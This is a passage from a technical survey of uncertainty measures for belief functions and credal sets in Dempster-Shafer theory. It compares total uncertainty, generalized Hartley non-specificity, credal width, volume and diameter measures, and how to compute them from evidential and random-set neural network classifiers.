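*Entropy of Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Jiroušek and Shenoy, 2016) and *A new definition of entropy of belief functions in the Dempster-Shafer theory* (Jiroušek and Shenoy, 2018) both keep GH and add the Shannon entropy of the plausibilities, rescaled to sum to one. Jiroušek and Shenoy chose this distribution because it is consistent with Dempster's rule of combination. Suppose there are 70 classes, and the evidence puts 0.30 on class 1, 0.01 on class 2, and 0.69 on the set of classes 2 to 70. The pignistic distribution makes class 1 fifteen times as probable as class 2. A second, independent piece of evidence with the same masses should square that ratio to 225, but after Dempster's rule the pignistic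 ratio is only 4.33. The rescaled plausibility of class 2 is 2.33 times that of class 1, and combining the evidence squares this ratio.

### Six requirements

Moral-García and Abellán (2020), in *Maximum of entropy for belief intervals under Evidence Theory*, list six properties that a total should have:

- *Probabilistic consistency*: for an ordinary distribution, the total is its Shannon entropy.
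- *Set consistency*: when one set A has all the mass, the total is log2 |A|.
- *Range*: the total lies between 0 and log2 |X|.
- *Subadditivity*: the total for a pair of questions never exceeds the sum of the totals for each.
- *Additivity*: the two are equal when the questions are unrelated.
- *Monotonicity*: the total never falls when the credal set grows.

A simple test of monotonicity moves 0.2 of the fair coin's mass from {heads} to {heads, tails}. This leaves 0.3 on heads, 0.5 on tails and 0.2 undecided, so the probability of heads now lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The credal set of this "doubtful coin" contains that of the fair coin, and the credal set of the unexamined coin contains both. The totals should therefore never fall from the fair coin to the doubtful coin, or from the doubtful coin to the unexamined one.

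| Measure | Fair coin | Doubtful coin | Unexamined coin | Photograph | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamata and Moral | 1 | 0.757 | 1 | 0.617 | subadditivity, monotonicity |
| Klir and Ramer | 1 | 0.965 | 1 | 0.887 | subadditivity, monotonicity |
| Pal and colleagues | 1 | 1.685 | 1 | 2.102 | range, subadditivity, monotonicity |
| Upper entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.485 | none |
| Maeda and Ichihashi | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.102 | set consistency, range |
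| Deng entropy | 1 | 1.802 | 1.585 | 2.522 | all but probabilistic consistency |
| Jiroušek and Shenoy | 1 | 1.180 | 2 | 1.950 | set consistency, range, subadditivity, monotonicity |

The totals of Lamata and Moral and of Klir and Ramer fall when the forecaster withdraws a claim, as if the forecaster had gained knowledge. The totals of Pal and colleagues and of Deng fail in a different way, because they are higher for the doubtful coin than for one that nobody has examined.

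An example with two coins shows why subadditivity is hard to satisfy. Suppose the evidence gives mass 0.5 to "both land heads" and 0.5 to "exactly one lands heads". These claims exclude each other, so the pair has one bit of conflict and half a bit of non-specificity. Each coin taken alone has 0.5 on heads and 0.5 undecided, which do not exclude each other. Lamata and Moral's total is 1.5 bits for the pair but 0.5 for each coin, for a sum of 1. Klir and Ramer's total is also 1.5 for the pair but 0.707 for each coin, for a sum of 1.415. Klir and Parviz admit that replacing discord with strife does not fix this, although they describe the violations as rare and very small. They considered dropping the requirement but could not justify doing so.

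Pal and colleagues' total fails subadditivity in a more contrived case. Two dials have three positions each, and each of the six one-to-one pairings of their positions has mass 1/6. The total is 4.17 bits for the pair of dials but 1.585 bits for each dial, which sum to only 3.17 bits.

The number of classes matters for monotonicity, as it did for Dempster's rule in the 70-class example. Moral-García and Abellán wrongly state that Jiroušek and Shenoy's measure is monotone. With 16 classes, each with mass 1/16, the total is 4 bits. If the mass on every class except cat moves to the pair made of that class and cat, the credal set grows from the uniform distribution alone to a larger set that contains it, yet the total falls to 3.83 bits. The total falls because the plausibility of cat rises to 1, which makes the rescaled plausibilities much less even. Jiroušek and Shenoy reject this kind of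 monotonicity because it relies on credal sets, which they consider incompatible with Dempster's rule. Their own "monotonicity" requires only that the vacuous prediction become more uncertain as the number of classes grows.

Upper entropy satisfies all six requirements, and Harmanec (2013), in *Toward a Characterization of Uncertainty Measure for the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a working paper from 1995, proves that no measure meeting a similar list can be smaller. For the photograph, the proof starts with the ordinary distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), whose uncertainty must be its entropy, 1.485 bits. Moving the 0.3 from {dog} to {cat, dog} cannot lower the uncertainty, and neither can moving the 0.2 from {fox} to the full set. These moves produce the photograph's mass function, so its total uncertainty is at least 1.485 bits. The same steps work from any distribution in any belief function's credal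 set, and the distribution with the highest entropy gives the largest lower bound, which is the upper entropy. Harmanec's requirements also imply an upper limit of log2 |X|, so an acceptable total for the photograph must lie between 1.485 and 1.585 bits. Harmanec did not know whether upper entropy was the only measure that met the list.

Upper entropy is harder to compute than a simple formula because it requires a search over the credal set. Moral-García and Abellán propose keeping only the belief and plausibility of single classes and maximising entropy within those bounds. This is easier and never gives a value smaller than the exact upper entropy. For the photograph, the two values are equal. Pellegrini and Brunelli consider the difficulty largely solved, since algorithms now compute the exact upper entropy efficiently in all but extreme cases.

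### Is ignorance worse than a fair coin?

Upper entropy is 1 bit for both the fair coin and the unexamined coin. It is at its maximum whenever the credal set contains the uniform distribution, so any further loss of knowledge leaves it unchanged. Jiroušek and Shenoy consider this a mistake, because they cannot imagine a prediction more uncertain than the vacuous one. If the uniform distribution must score log2 |X| and the vacuous prediction must score higher, total uncertainty cannot satisfy set consistency or stay within the usual range. They therefore drop both requirements and let the total rise to 2 log2 |X|, which it reaches only for the vacuous prediction. Their measure gives the unexamined coin 2 bits, as does Maeda and Ichihashi's.

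*On the Effectiveness of Measures of Uncertainty of Basic Belief Assignments* (Dezert and Tchamova, 2022) tests 45 measures of total uncertainty against four requirements. A measure must be 0 when one class has all the mass, increase with the number of classes for the vacuous prediction, agree with Shannon entropy on ordinary probability distributions, and reach its maximum only at the vacuous prediction. Forty of the measures fail at least one requirement. Upper entropy and Deng entropy both fail the last one. The five that pass include Maeda and Ichihashi's measure and Jiroušek and Shenoy's.

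Dezert and Tchamova left subadditivity out because they believed it was incompatible with a unique maximum at ignorance. Maeda and Ichihashi's measure is a counterexample, since it passes all four tests and, as Jiroušek and Shenoy note, is subadditive. Dezert and Tchamova also ask why ignorance about 40 combinations should count for no more than ignorance about 5 options plus ignorance about 8. The two amounts are equal on a logarithmic scale, since log2 40 = log2 5 + log2 8, or about 5.32 bits.

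Adding GH to upper entropy distinguishes the two coins, but it counts ignorance twice. For the unexamined coin, upper entropy is already 1 bit because the forecaster cannot rule out a fair coin, and GH adds another bit for the same reason. Abellan and Moral, in *Completing a Total Uncertainty Measure in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1999), also found cases that intuitively differ but get the same value from Maeda and Ichihashi's measure, and proposed a further correction factor.

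Upper entropy gives a fair coin and an unexamined coin the same value, and there is a good defence of this. Someone who must call heads or tails will be right half the time with the fair coin and can do no better with the unexamined one. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker similarly argue in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) that a known uniform distribution is already a kind of worst case for prediction, although ignorance is the poorer state of knowledge. Moral-García and Abellán add that a measure of total uncertainty need not detect every change in the evidence if its conflict and non-specificity parts do. The defence then depends on whether upper entropy can be divided into those parts.

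### Splitting the total

*Disaggregation* subtracts a measure of either non-specificity or conflict from upper entropy and takes the remainder as the other. Using GH to measure non-specificity leaves conflict as the remainder, while using lower entropy to measure conflict leaves non-specificity, which is then upper entropy minus lower entropy. The photograph's 1.485 bits divide very differently under the two choices.

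| Split | Non-specificity | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Upper entropy minus GH | 0.617 | 0.868 |
| Upper entropy minus lower entropy | 1.485 | 0 |

The 0.868 bits of conflict are hard to explain, since all the photograph's focal sets contain cat, so none contradicts another. Moral-García and Abellán consider it inconsistent for Jiroušek and Shenoy's conflict term to be positive in such a case, and the objection also applies to this split. The split based on lower entropy avoids it. But the entropy gap depends on where the probabilities lie as well as on how much they vary. If the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the gap is 0.029 bits, and if it is between 0 and 0.2, the gap is 0.722 bits. GH is 0.2 bits in both cases. Hüllermeier and colleagues argue that a predictor's uncertainty should be higher for the interval around one half, where the more likely side is unknown. In their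 tests of classifiers that may abstain, the remainders from both splits ranked predictions worse than the other measures.

Hüllermeier and colleagues also object to the result for the vacuous prediction. Total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum there, so the sum leaves 0 for aleatoric uncertainty. But someone who knows nothing about a coin does not know that its tosses are free of chance. They report Klir's answer that the parts need not satisfy the axioms as long as the total does. They accept a value of 0 for lower entropy, provided that we read it as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. The unexamined coin might have two heads, so the forecaster cannot guarantee any randomness. It is also natural for a lower bound to rise as the credal set shrinks, although that would be a defect in a measure of uncertainty.

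The split based on GH still fails under this reading. The credal set for the photograph contains the distribution that gives cat probability 1, which has an entropy of 0, so 0.868 bits cannot be a lower bound on the photograph's randomness. It is also unclear whether the two quantities should be added. Hüllermeier and colleagues say that GH concerns a forecaster's knowledge of a probability distribution, whereas entropy concerns the randomness of outcomes under a distribution. They consider reporting aleatoric uncertainty as the interval from lower to upper entropy, here 0 to 1.485 bits, and reporting epistemic uncertainty separately.

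For two classes they also propose a sum in a different unit. If the probability of heads lies between a and b, the epistemic part is b − a, the aleatoric part is the smaller of a and 1 − b, and the total is the smaller of 1 − a and b. For the doubtful coin, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the epistemic part is 0.2, the aleatoric part is 0.3, and the total is 0.5. The fair coin also has a total of 0.5, all of it aleatoric, and the unexamined coin has a total of 1, all of it epistemic. The vacuous prediction still has an aleatoric part of 0, which is again only a lower bound.

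Pellegrini and Brunelli object more generally to adding conflict and non-specificity. A plain sum gives the two terms equal weight, and nobody has justified that choice. The terms may also have different ranges. For ten classes, GH in the total of Pal and colleagues can reach 3.32 bits, whereas the conflict term can reach almost 10 bits because the mass can be spread over 1,023 possible focal sets.

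The best reply is that both terms count yes-or-no questions. For the photograph, identifying the focal set the evidence points to would take about 1.485 questions, and then identifying the true outcome within that set would take about 0.617. The sum, 2.102, is exactly the total of Pal and colleagues. This justifies adding the terms, but it also explains why the total exceeds its proper range, since someone who wants to know the animal doesn't need to identify the focal set. Sharing a unit also doesn't make the two terms equally important. A hospital that can order another scan may care much more about the uncertainty the scan would reduce, and equal weights would hide that part.

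### Sixty-five measures

Pellegrini and Brunelli collect 65 measures, 43 of them from the last decade and 10 from the last three years. They divide the history into four phases, following *A numerical comparative study of uncertainty measures in the Dempster–Shafer evidence theory* (Urbani, Gasparini and Brunelli, 2023). Until 1987, researchers proposed measures heuristically, with little attention to formal properties. From 1988 to 1995, they looked for measures of total uncertainty and studied what properties these should satisfy. Few new measures appeared over the next twenty years, but many more have been proposed since 2016.

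Deng entropy has contributed more to this growth than any other measure. In Pellegrini and Brunelli's family tree of the measures, 15 of the 82 lines of descent start from Deng entropy, and GH is next with seven. Abellán had published a critique of Deng entropy's properties by 2017, and many of the measures derived from it share its faults. Pellegrini and Brunelli suggest that its continued popularity may reflect status quo bias. Dezert and Tchamova wrote that non-effective measures "have bloomed like mushrooms since 2016" and complained that most of the newer papers ignore the basic properties.

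For many of the measures, nobody has checked even the common requirements. Some inventors gave numerical examples instead of proofs, but examples can mislead. Moving mass onto pairs that include cat lowers Jiroušek and Shenoy's total when there are 16 classes, but the same move raises it from 3 to 3.18 bits when there are eight. Other inventors reject the requirements. Pellegrini and Brunelli quote Deng and Wang, who argued in 2021 that a measure need not be additive or subadditive.

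Urbani and colleagues compared measures by simulation and found that those with similar formulas can behave differently. They concluded that no measure has proved superior to the rest. Dezert and Tchamova were also dissatisfied with the five measures that passed their tests, because each first replaces the belief function with a probability distribution, and the choice of distribution seems arbitrary to them. They show, for instance, that with mass 0.2 on one class and 0.8 on a pair of others, the rescaled plausibilities in Jiroušek and Shenoy's measure give the single class a probability of about 0.11, although its belief and plausibility are both exactly 0.2. They hope for a measure of total uncertainty that is not a sum of conflict and non-specificity, because they think the two are too interwoven for a sum to describe.

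## Non-specificity and the width of a credal set

Belief and plausibility can be read as lower and upper bounds on the probability of a class or an event. The gap between the bounds, called the *credal width*, is a measure of ignorance. GH does not use the bounds directly, but with two classes it equals the credal width.

### Two classes

Suppose a forecast about a coin puts mass a on {heads}, b on {tails} and c on {heads, tails}. The lower probability of heads is a. The upper probability is a + c, because all the undivided mass may go to heads. The width is therefore c, and the same reasoning gives c for tails. In the formula for GH, the single outcomes contribute nothing and the pair contributes c × log2 2, so

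GH = c = upper probability − lower probability.

For the doubtful coin, both measures are 0.2.

This holds for every credal set on two classes. Such a set is an interval from l to u for the probability of heads, and the mass function that puts l on {heads}, 1 − u on {tails} and u − l on the pair reproduces it. Chau and colleagues mention experiments by Hoarau and co-workers in which GH and the two-class width correlated perfectly, as they would on any data.

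### Three classes and more

With more classes, each class has its own width. The width of a class is the total mass on the focal sets that contain it together with at least one other class. Adding up the widths counts each of these sets once for every member:

Σ [Pl(x) − Bel(x)] = Σ m(A) |A|, where the right-hand sum runs over sets A of two or more classes.

The sum of the widths grows linearly with the size of a set, while GH grows with its logarithm. For the photograph, the widths of cat, dog and fox are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2, or 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3.

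With three classes the two measures nearly agree. Half the summed widths is 1 for a pair and 1.5 for all three classes, while GH is 1 and 1.585. This small difference can still reverse the ranking of two forecasts. A forecast with 0.65 on all three classes and 0.35 on cat has summed widths of 1.95 and a GH of 1.03. A forecast with all its mass on {cat, dog} has summed widths of 2 and a GH of 1.

An event that combines several classes also has a width, which is the gap between its upper and lower probability. This gap equals the total mass on focal sets with members both inside and outside the event. The *largest event gap* is the greatest such gap over all events. The table compares four forecasts over eight classes.

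| Forecast | GH | Summed widths | Largest event gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mass on a pair | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 on one class, 0.3 on all eight | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 on one class, 0.4 on all eight | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| All mass on all eight | 3 | 8 | 1 |

By GH, the pair is slightly less specific than the forecast with 0.3 on all eight classes. Summed widths reverse that order, while by the largest event gap the pair is more than three times as imprecise. If the mass on all eight classes rises to 0.4, the pair becomes the more specific forecast by GH but remains the less specific one by the event gap. The two kinds of forecast are equally imprecise when that mass is 1/3 by GH, 1/4 by summed widths, and 1 by the event gap.

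The measures disagree because the forecasts are imprecise in different ways. The pair excludes six classes but gives no information about which of the other two is correct. The forecast with 0.3 on all eight excludes no class, but it confines the probability of every event to an interval no wider than 0.3. The event gap reflects that difference, but it is 1 for both the pair and complete ignorance.

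### GH for any credal set

Many credal sets do not come from a mass function. Chau and colleagues, for example, train ten classifiers and define the lower probability of each event as the smallest probability any of them gives it. This lower probability need not be a belief function, so there may be no masses to put into the formula for GH.

Abellán and Moral (1999), in *A Non-specificity Measure for Convex Sets of Probability Distributions*, proposed a way around this, and the journal version followed in 2000. They start from the lower probability f(A) of every event A and compute weights with the *Möbius inverse*:

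m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A∖B| f(B), where the sum runs over all subsets B of A,

and |A∖B| is the number of members of A that are not in B. For a single class, the weight is its lower probability. For a pair, it is the lower probability of the pair minus those of its two members. For a set of three, the formula subtracts the three pairs and adds back the three single classes. In the photograph, {cat, dog} gets 0.8 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.3, and the full set gets 1 − (0.8 + 0.5 + 0) + (0.5 + 0 + 0) = 0.2. These are the original masses, and the inverse always recovers them when the lower probability is a belief function. GH is then the sum of m(A) log2 |A|, as before, although the work grows steeply with the number of classes.

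For three classes, the whole calculation reduces to

GH = 0.585 × (U − 1) + 0.415 × (1 − L),

where U is the sum of the three upper probabilities, L is the sum of the three lower probabilities, and the constants are log2 3 − 1 and 2 − log2 3. The photograph has U = 1.7 and L = 0.5, which gives 0.617 bits. The summed widths are (U − 1) + (1 − L), so they combine the same two quantities with equal weights.

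Abellán and Moral prove that this extended GH never falls when the credal set grows. Enlarging the set can only reduce lower probabilities or leave them unchanged, and reducing the lower probability of any event, with the others fixed, never reduces GH. The proof uses the alternating signs of the logarithm's derivatives, the same property that Bronevich and Lepskiy used for belief functions. It follows that GH is never negative, because every credal set contains at least one distribution, and a set with only one distribution has a GH of 0.

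### Two linked coins

The weights from the Möbius inverse can be negative, which makes subadditivity fail for Bronevich and Rozenberg's credal set on pairs. The four outcomes can be represented by tosses of two coins. A forecaster knows that each coin is fair but suspects that they are linked. At one extreme the coins always land the same way, and at the other they always land differently. The credal set contains these two distributions and every mixture of them.

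No single result, such as "both heads", has a positive lower probability, because one of the two extremes rules it out. The same goes for "the coins agree" and "the coins differ". An event about one coin, such as "the first coin lands heads", has probability 0.5 throughout. There are four of these events, each containing two results. Any event that contains three of the four results has a lower probability of 0.5. The Möbius inverse then gives these weights:

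- 0.5 for each of the four events about one coin,
- 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 for each of the four sets of three results,
- 1 − 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 1 for the set of all four results.

The weights sum to one, but a weight of −0.5 cannot be a share of belief. The generalized Hartley measure (GH) is 2 × 1 − 2 × 1.585 + 1 × 2, or about 0.83 bits, where 2, −2 and 1 are the total weights on sets of two, three and four elements, and 1, 1.585 and 2 are the base-2 logarithms of those sizes.

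Each coin taken alone has one known distribution and scores 0. The proof of subadditivity for belief functions treats one focal set at a time. A set of pairs never has more members than the product of the sizes of its two projections, so the logarithm of its size is at most the sum of theirs. Multiplying by a positive mass preserves this inequality, but multiplying by a negative weight reverses it. Here, each of the four sets of three results has a weight of −0.5. The logarithm of its size is 1.585, which is 0.415 less than the total of 2 for its projections. Multiplied by −0.5 and added over the four sets, these differences account for the entire excess of 0.83 bits.

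Abellán and Moral originally claimed that GH was subadditive for all credal sets. Their proof assumed that every joint distribution in the set is a mixture of products of marginal distributions. In the coin example, the only such product makes all four results equally likely, so the assumption rules out any dependence between the coins. Abellán and Moral withdrew the claim in a 2005 article that proposed upper minus lower entropy as an alternative, and wrote that they no longer considered subadditivity a reasonable requirement for general credal sets.

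The linked coins support that change of mind. The forecaster is ignorant only about the link, which neither coin reveals by itself, so the ignorance should show up only in the pair. A second failure is that merging outcomes can raise GH. If we merge the four results into "the coins agree" and "the coins differ", the forecaster knows nothing about which is true, and GH rises from 0.83 to 1 bit.

Bronevich and Rozenberg use the example to show that no extension can avoid both failures. A subadditive measure must give the linked coins 0, since each coin alone scores 0. A measure that never rises when outcomes merge must give the linked coins at least the value it gives to complete ignorance about two outcomes, and that value must be positive for the measure to be useful.

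### What lower probabilities leave out

GH depends on a credal set only through its lower probabilities, and different sets can share them. Abellán and Moral give an example that can be stated with the three animals. In a narrow credal set, fox can have any probability, and cat and dog split the rest equally, which gives a segment from (0, 0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0). A wider set is the four-sided region whose corners are the two ends of that segment, (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Both sets have the lower probabilities of a mass function with 0.5 on {cat, fox} and 0.5 on {dog, fox}, so GH is 1 bit for both.

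Abellán and Moral defend the tie, arguing that the extra distributions only allow probability to move from fox to the other animals in two steps instead of one, which adds no imprecision. But if we learn that the animal is not a fox, cat and dog each have a probability of exactly 0.5 in the narrow set, while the probability of cat can be anything from 0 to 1 in the wider set. The narrow set therefore includes the information that cat and dog are equally likely, which GH does not capture.

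The same limitation can make GH exceed upper entropy. In another example from Bronevich and Rozenberg, a forecaster with 100 classes knows only that one particular class is at least as probable as 64 of the others combined. The most even distribution that satisfies this constraint gives the favoured class 8/51, the 64 classes 8/51 between them, and each of the remaining 35 classes 1/51. The upper entropy is therefore log2 51, or about 5.67 bits. The lower probabilities are those of a mass function that puts 0.5 on the 36 classes outside the group of 64 and 0.5 on all 100 classes, so GH is log2 60, or about 5.91 bits.

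GH is too high here because it measures the largest credal set with these lower probabilities, which includes distributions that are inconsistent with what the forecaster knows. Conflict, calculated as upper entropy minus GH, is then −0.23 bits. This difference is never negative for belief functions, but it can be for credal sets in general, so the split is not valid for them.

### Two other extensions

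Bronevich and Rozenberg compare this extension with two others. One, which Bronevich and Klir introduced, is the largest GH among all belief functions whose credal sets fit inside the given one. This *inner GH* is subadditive and never exceeds upper entropy. But the only belief functions whose credal sets fit inside that of the linked coins are single distributions, so the coins' inner GH is 0, the same value they would have if the forecaster knew how they were linked.

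The other measure is new in their paper and uses Hartley's idea of counting. Two distributions are fully contradictory if no outcome has a positive probability under both. The measure is the logarithm of the largest number of distributions in the credal set, every two of which are fully contradictory. If the forecaster knows only that the truth lies in a set A, that number is |A|, with one distribution for each member, and the result is Hartley's log2 |A|. The two extreme distributions for the linked coins are fully contradictory, so the coins score 1 bit.

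| | GH from lower probabilities | Inner GH | Count of contradictory distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked coins | 0.83 | 0 | 1 |
| Photograph | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0 |
| Subadditive | no | yes | no |
| Can rise when outcomes merge | yes | yes | no |
| Zero only for a single distribution | yes | no | no |
| Can exceed upper entropy | yes | no | no |
| Meets both additivity rules | yes | yes | no |

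The count scores the photograph 0 because every distribution in its credal set gives cat at least 0.5, so no two are fully contradictory. With two classes, even an interval from 0.01 to 0.99 scores 0. This makes the count nearly useless for ranking classifier outputs, which seldom rule anything out completely. Bronevich and Rozenberg suggest counting distributions that differ by at least some chosen amount, but they leave the idea for later work. They consider sensitivity and good behaviour under merging more important than subadditivity.

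For ranking forecasts, the original extension remains the most useful of the three, since it alone is positive whenever the forecaster is undecided between distributions. Its faults disappear for credal sets whose lower probability is a belief function, and some methods always produce such sets. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to turn a classifier's scores into sets of labels that contain the truth at a chosen rate. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) studies a credal set built from such predictions, in which the upper probability of an event is the largest score among its labels. The focal sets of this credal set are nested, no mass is negative, and GH reduces to Higashi and Klir's formula for possibility distributions.

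### Volume

A credal set is a geometric shape, and Abellán and Moral tried measuring its size by volume before they turned to GH. They gave up on volume because they could not make it continuous while keeping it positive for flat shapes. *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier, 2023) examines the idea in detail.

Volume works for two classes because the credal set is then a segment whose length is √2 times the width, so volume ranks forecasts exactly as GH does. Sale and colleagues show that volume satisfies nearly all the usual requirements in this case, though additivity holds only in special situations.

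For three classes, the credal set lies in a triangle and its volume is an area. Putting all mass on {cat, dog} gives a segment, which has area 0, the same as the single point for a fair coin, although the forecaster has no idea which of the two animals it is. Sale and colleagues describe a sequence of ever flatter triangles whose area shrinks to 0 while the uncertainty along the base remains. Using length for segments and area for everything else does not help, because a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 0.1 would score 0.05 while its base alone would score 1, making a part more uncertain than the whole.

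Credal sets with the same GH can also differ in area. Mass of 1/3 on each of the three pairs of animals gives a hexagon that covers two thirds of the triangle, while all mass on {cat, dog} gives a line segment with zero area. GH is 1 bit in both cases. Abellán and Moral take such cases as evidence that imprecision and volume are separate things.

Sale and colleagues also prove that, as the number of classes grows, most of a credal set's volume lies close to its boundary, so a slight change to the boundary can remove almost all the volume. With 100 classes, for example, moving a tenth of the mass from the full set to a single class keeps the credal set's shape but shrinks it to 0.9 of its size in each of 99 dimensions. This leaves 0.9^99, or about 0.003%, of the volume, while GH and the largest event gap both fall by only 10%. Since the boundary of a credal set usually depends on arbitrary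 choices, such as how many classifiers to train, volume is a poor guide to ignorance when there are more than two classes.

### The largest disagreement

Chau and colleagues compare the most optimistic and most pessimistic readings of a credal set. They choose a family of test functions, each assigning a number to every class, and use the upper and lower probabilities to compute an upper and a lower expected value for each function. The largest difference between a function's upper and lower expected values is the *maximum mean imprecision*. If the test functions only indicate whether an event occurs, it is the largest gap between an event's upper and lower probabilities.

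The maximum mean imprecision measures how much of a forecast is left open, whatever the number of classes. Suppose a forecaster gives a distribution weight 1 − ε and lets the remaining ε follow any distribution. The maximum mean imprecision is then ε. If the trusted distribution puts all its probability on one of n classes, GH is ε × log2 n and the summed widths are ε × n, so both grow with n. Chau and colleagues also give an upper bound that is easier to compute, one minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the single classes. For a belief function, this is the mass on sets of more than one class. The bound is exact for the photograph, at 0.5. With mass 1/3 on each pair of animals, the bound is 1 but the true value is 2/3.

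Chau and colleagues tested classifiers that may abstain and found almost identical results for GH and maximum mean imprecision. They suggested that the two measures might be equivalent for any number of classes, but the eight-class table shows that they are not. Putting all mass on a pair of classes gives a larger event gap but a smaller GH than putting 0.6 on one class and 0.4 on the set of all eight. The forecasts in those tests came from ensembles of ten classifiers, which may rarely produce such contrasts.

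González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, derive the same quantity from distances. The *total-variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The *diameter* of a credal set is the largest total-variation distance between two of its members. For every event, some member gives it the upper probability and another the lower, so the diameter equals the largest event gap. González-García and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by half the diameter, so for two classes their measure is half the width. Halving ensures that this measure never exceeds their measure of total uncertainty.

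The diameter of the photograph's credal set is 0.5, the total-variation distance from (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Neither this diameter nor GH depends on where in the triangle the set lies. González-García and colleagues criticise measures based on upper and lower probabilities because different credal sets can have the same upper and lower probabilities. The total-variation diameter has the same weakness, since it is 1 for both the narrow and the wide set of animals in Abellán and Moral's example. If the classes have an order, as ages do, a *Wasserstein* distance can be used instead, which counts a disagreement between neighbouring classes as smaller than one between distant classes.

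Because the diameter depends on the two most distant members, one bad member can determine it. González-García and colleagues tested this with credal sets built from image classifiers that fitted the training data well. When they added a classifier that always predicted the same class with certainty, the diameter rose to nearly 1 for almost every image. It was slightly lower for the few images where the good classifiers gave some probability to the bad classifier's class, so the images that confused the good classifiers appeared less uncertain.

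The other measures tested, including GH, seemed less affected. Suppose there are ten classes, the good classifiers are all certain of cat, and the bad one is certain of fox. GH is then 1 bit out of a possible 3.32. If some of the good classifiers are instead certain of dog, GH rises to 1.585 bits, while the diameter stays at 1. The bad classifier inflates GH too, but GH can still reflect disagreement among the good ones.

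## Computing non-specificity from a classifier's output

Few classifiers output a mass function, so computing GH usually means building one first, and the construction method can affect the result as much as the formula does. For the same output of an evidential neural network, published methods give a GH of 0, 0.37 or about 0.75 bits.

### Networks that output masses

The simplest case is a network whose last layer produces the masses. Thierry Denœux designed such a layer, the *evidential neural network*, and Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, attached it to a deep image classifier. The layer stores a number of prototypes, which are reference points in the space of image features, and learns how strongly each one belongs to each class. A new image goes through three steps:

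- Each prototype gives support s = α exp(−(ηd)²), where d is its distance from the image, and α (between 0 and 1) and η are learned numbers.
- The support s becomes mass on single classes, in proportion to the prototype's class memberships. The remaining 1 − s goes to the full set.
- Dempster's rule combines the mass functions of all the prototypes.

Suppose there are three classes and two prototypes, a pure cat with support 0.6 and a pure dog with support 0.5. Multiplying the masses gives 0.3 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.2 to the full set. The other 0.3 is conflict, which Dempster's rule discards. After rescaling, the full set has mass 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, so GH is 0.286 × log₂ 3, or about 0.453 bits.

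The layer puts mass only on single classes and the full set. Single classes contribute nothing to GH, so for K classes the formula reduces to m(full set) × log2 K. An image far from every prototype scores close to the maximum. Because the layer cannot put mass on {cat, dog}, it cannot represent that an animal is a cat or a dog but not a fox.

Training also affects GH. In a worked example by Tong and colleagues, a forecast with 0.5 on the true class and 0.5 on another has a loss of 0.602. Under the most cautious setting, moving 0.1 from each class to the full set raises the loss to 0.796, so training pushes GH towards zero.

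For ten classes, Tong and colleagues' network outputs eleven masses, one for each class and one for the full set. The next layer computes the expected utility of answering with each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of classes, so that the classifier can reply "cat or dog" when it is unsure. Manchingal and colleagues, who include this classifier in their evaluation framework, incorrectly describe it as predicting masses for all 1,023 sets.

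This mix-up probably explains a strange result from Manchingal and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they report an average GH of 1.609 nats for this classifier (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), with a standard deviation of only 0.003. The value is practically the same for right and wrong answers, and they conclude that the model is imprecise by design.

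Someone might, however, rescale the 1,023 utilities to sum to one and treat them as masses. In Tong and colleagues' example, a set that contains the true class has a utility of 0.8 if it has two members and 0.68 if it has three. Extending those utilities to ten classes and applying the GH formula gives 1.611 nats. If the classifier puts no mass on the full set, the result is the same however it spreads its mass over the ten classes, because the spread doesn't change the total utility of all sets of a given size. This mistake would produce a nearly constant 1.609.

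### Random-set networks

A network that can put mass on pairs and larger sets of classes needs an output for each set. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) limits the number of outputs by choosing a fixed list of sets, the *budget*, in advance. The network outputs a belief for each set on the list. Its training target is 1 for every set that contains the true class and 0 for the others. These are the values of the belief function that puts mass 1 on the true class.

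The Möbius inverse then gives the masses. Suppose the budget contains the three single animals and {cat, dog}, and the network outputs beliefs of 0.5 for cat, 0 for dog, 0 for fox and 0.8 for {cat, dog}. The mass of {cat, dog} is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.3. The masses add up to 0.8, and the recipe assigns the remaining 0.2 to the full set. These are the masses of the running example, so GH is 0.617 bits.

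A network's outputs may not form a valid belief function. If the belief in dog were 0.35, the pair's mass would be 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.35 = −0.05. The training loss penalises negative masses and masses that sum to more than one, but some can remain after training. Manchingal and colleagues then set the negative masses to zero and again give the full set whatever mass is needed to bring the total to one. Here the full set gets 0.15 and GH is 0.238 bits, compared with 0.267 if the negative mass is kept.

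They choose the budget from the training images:

- A standard network turns each image into a list of features, and a further step compresses these to three dimensions.
- For each class, they fit an ellipsoid that covers 95% of its images.
- They measure how much the ellipsoids in each group of classes overlap, and keep the groups with the most overlap.

The budget has 20 groups for ten classes, 200 for a hundred, and 3,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, in addition to the single classes. Selecting the groups takes 2 minutes for CIFAR-10 and an hour for ImageNet. Manchingal and colleagues found that a short list often works better than the full collection of sets, which makes training harder. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* uses every non-empty set by default and keeps the budget as an option for larger problems.

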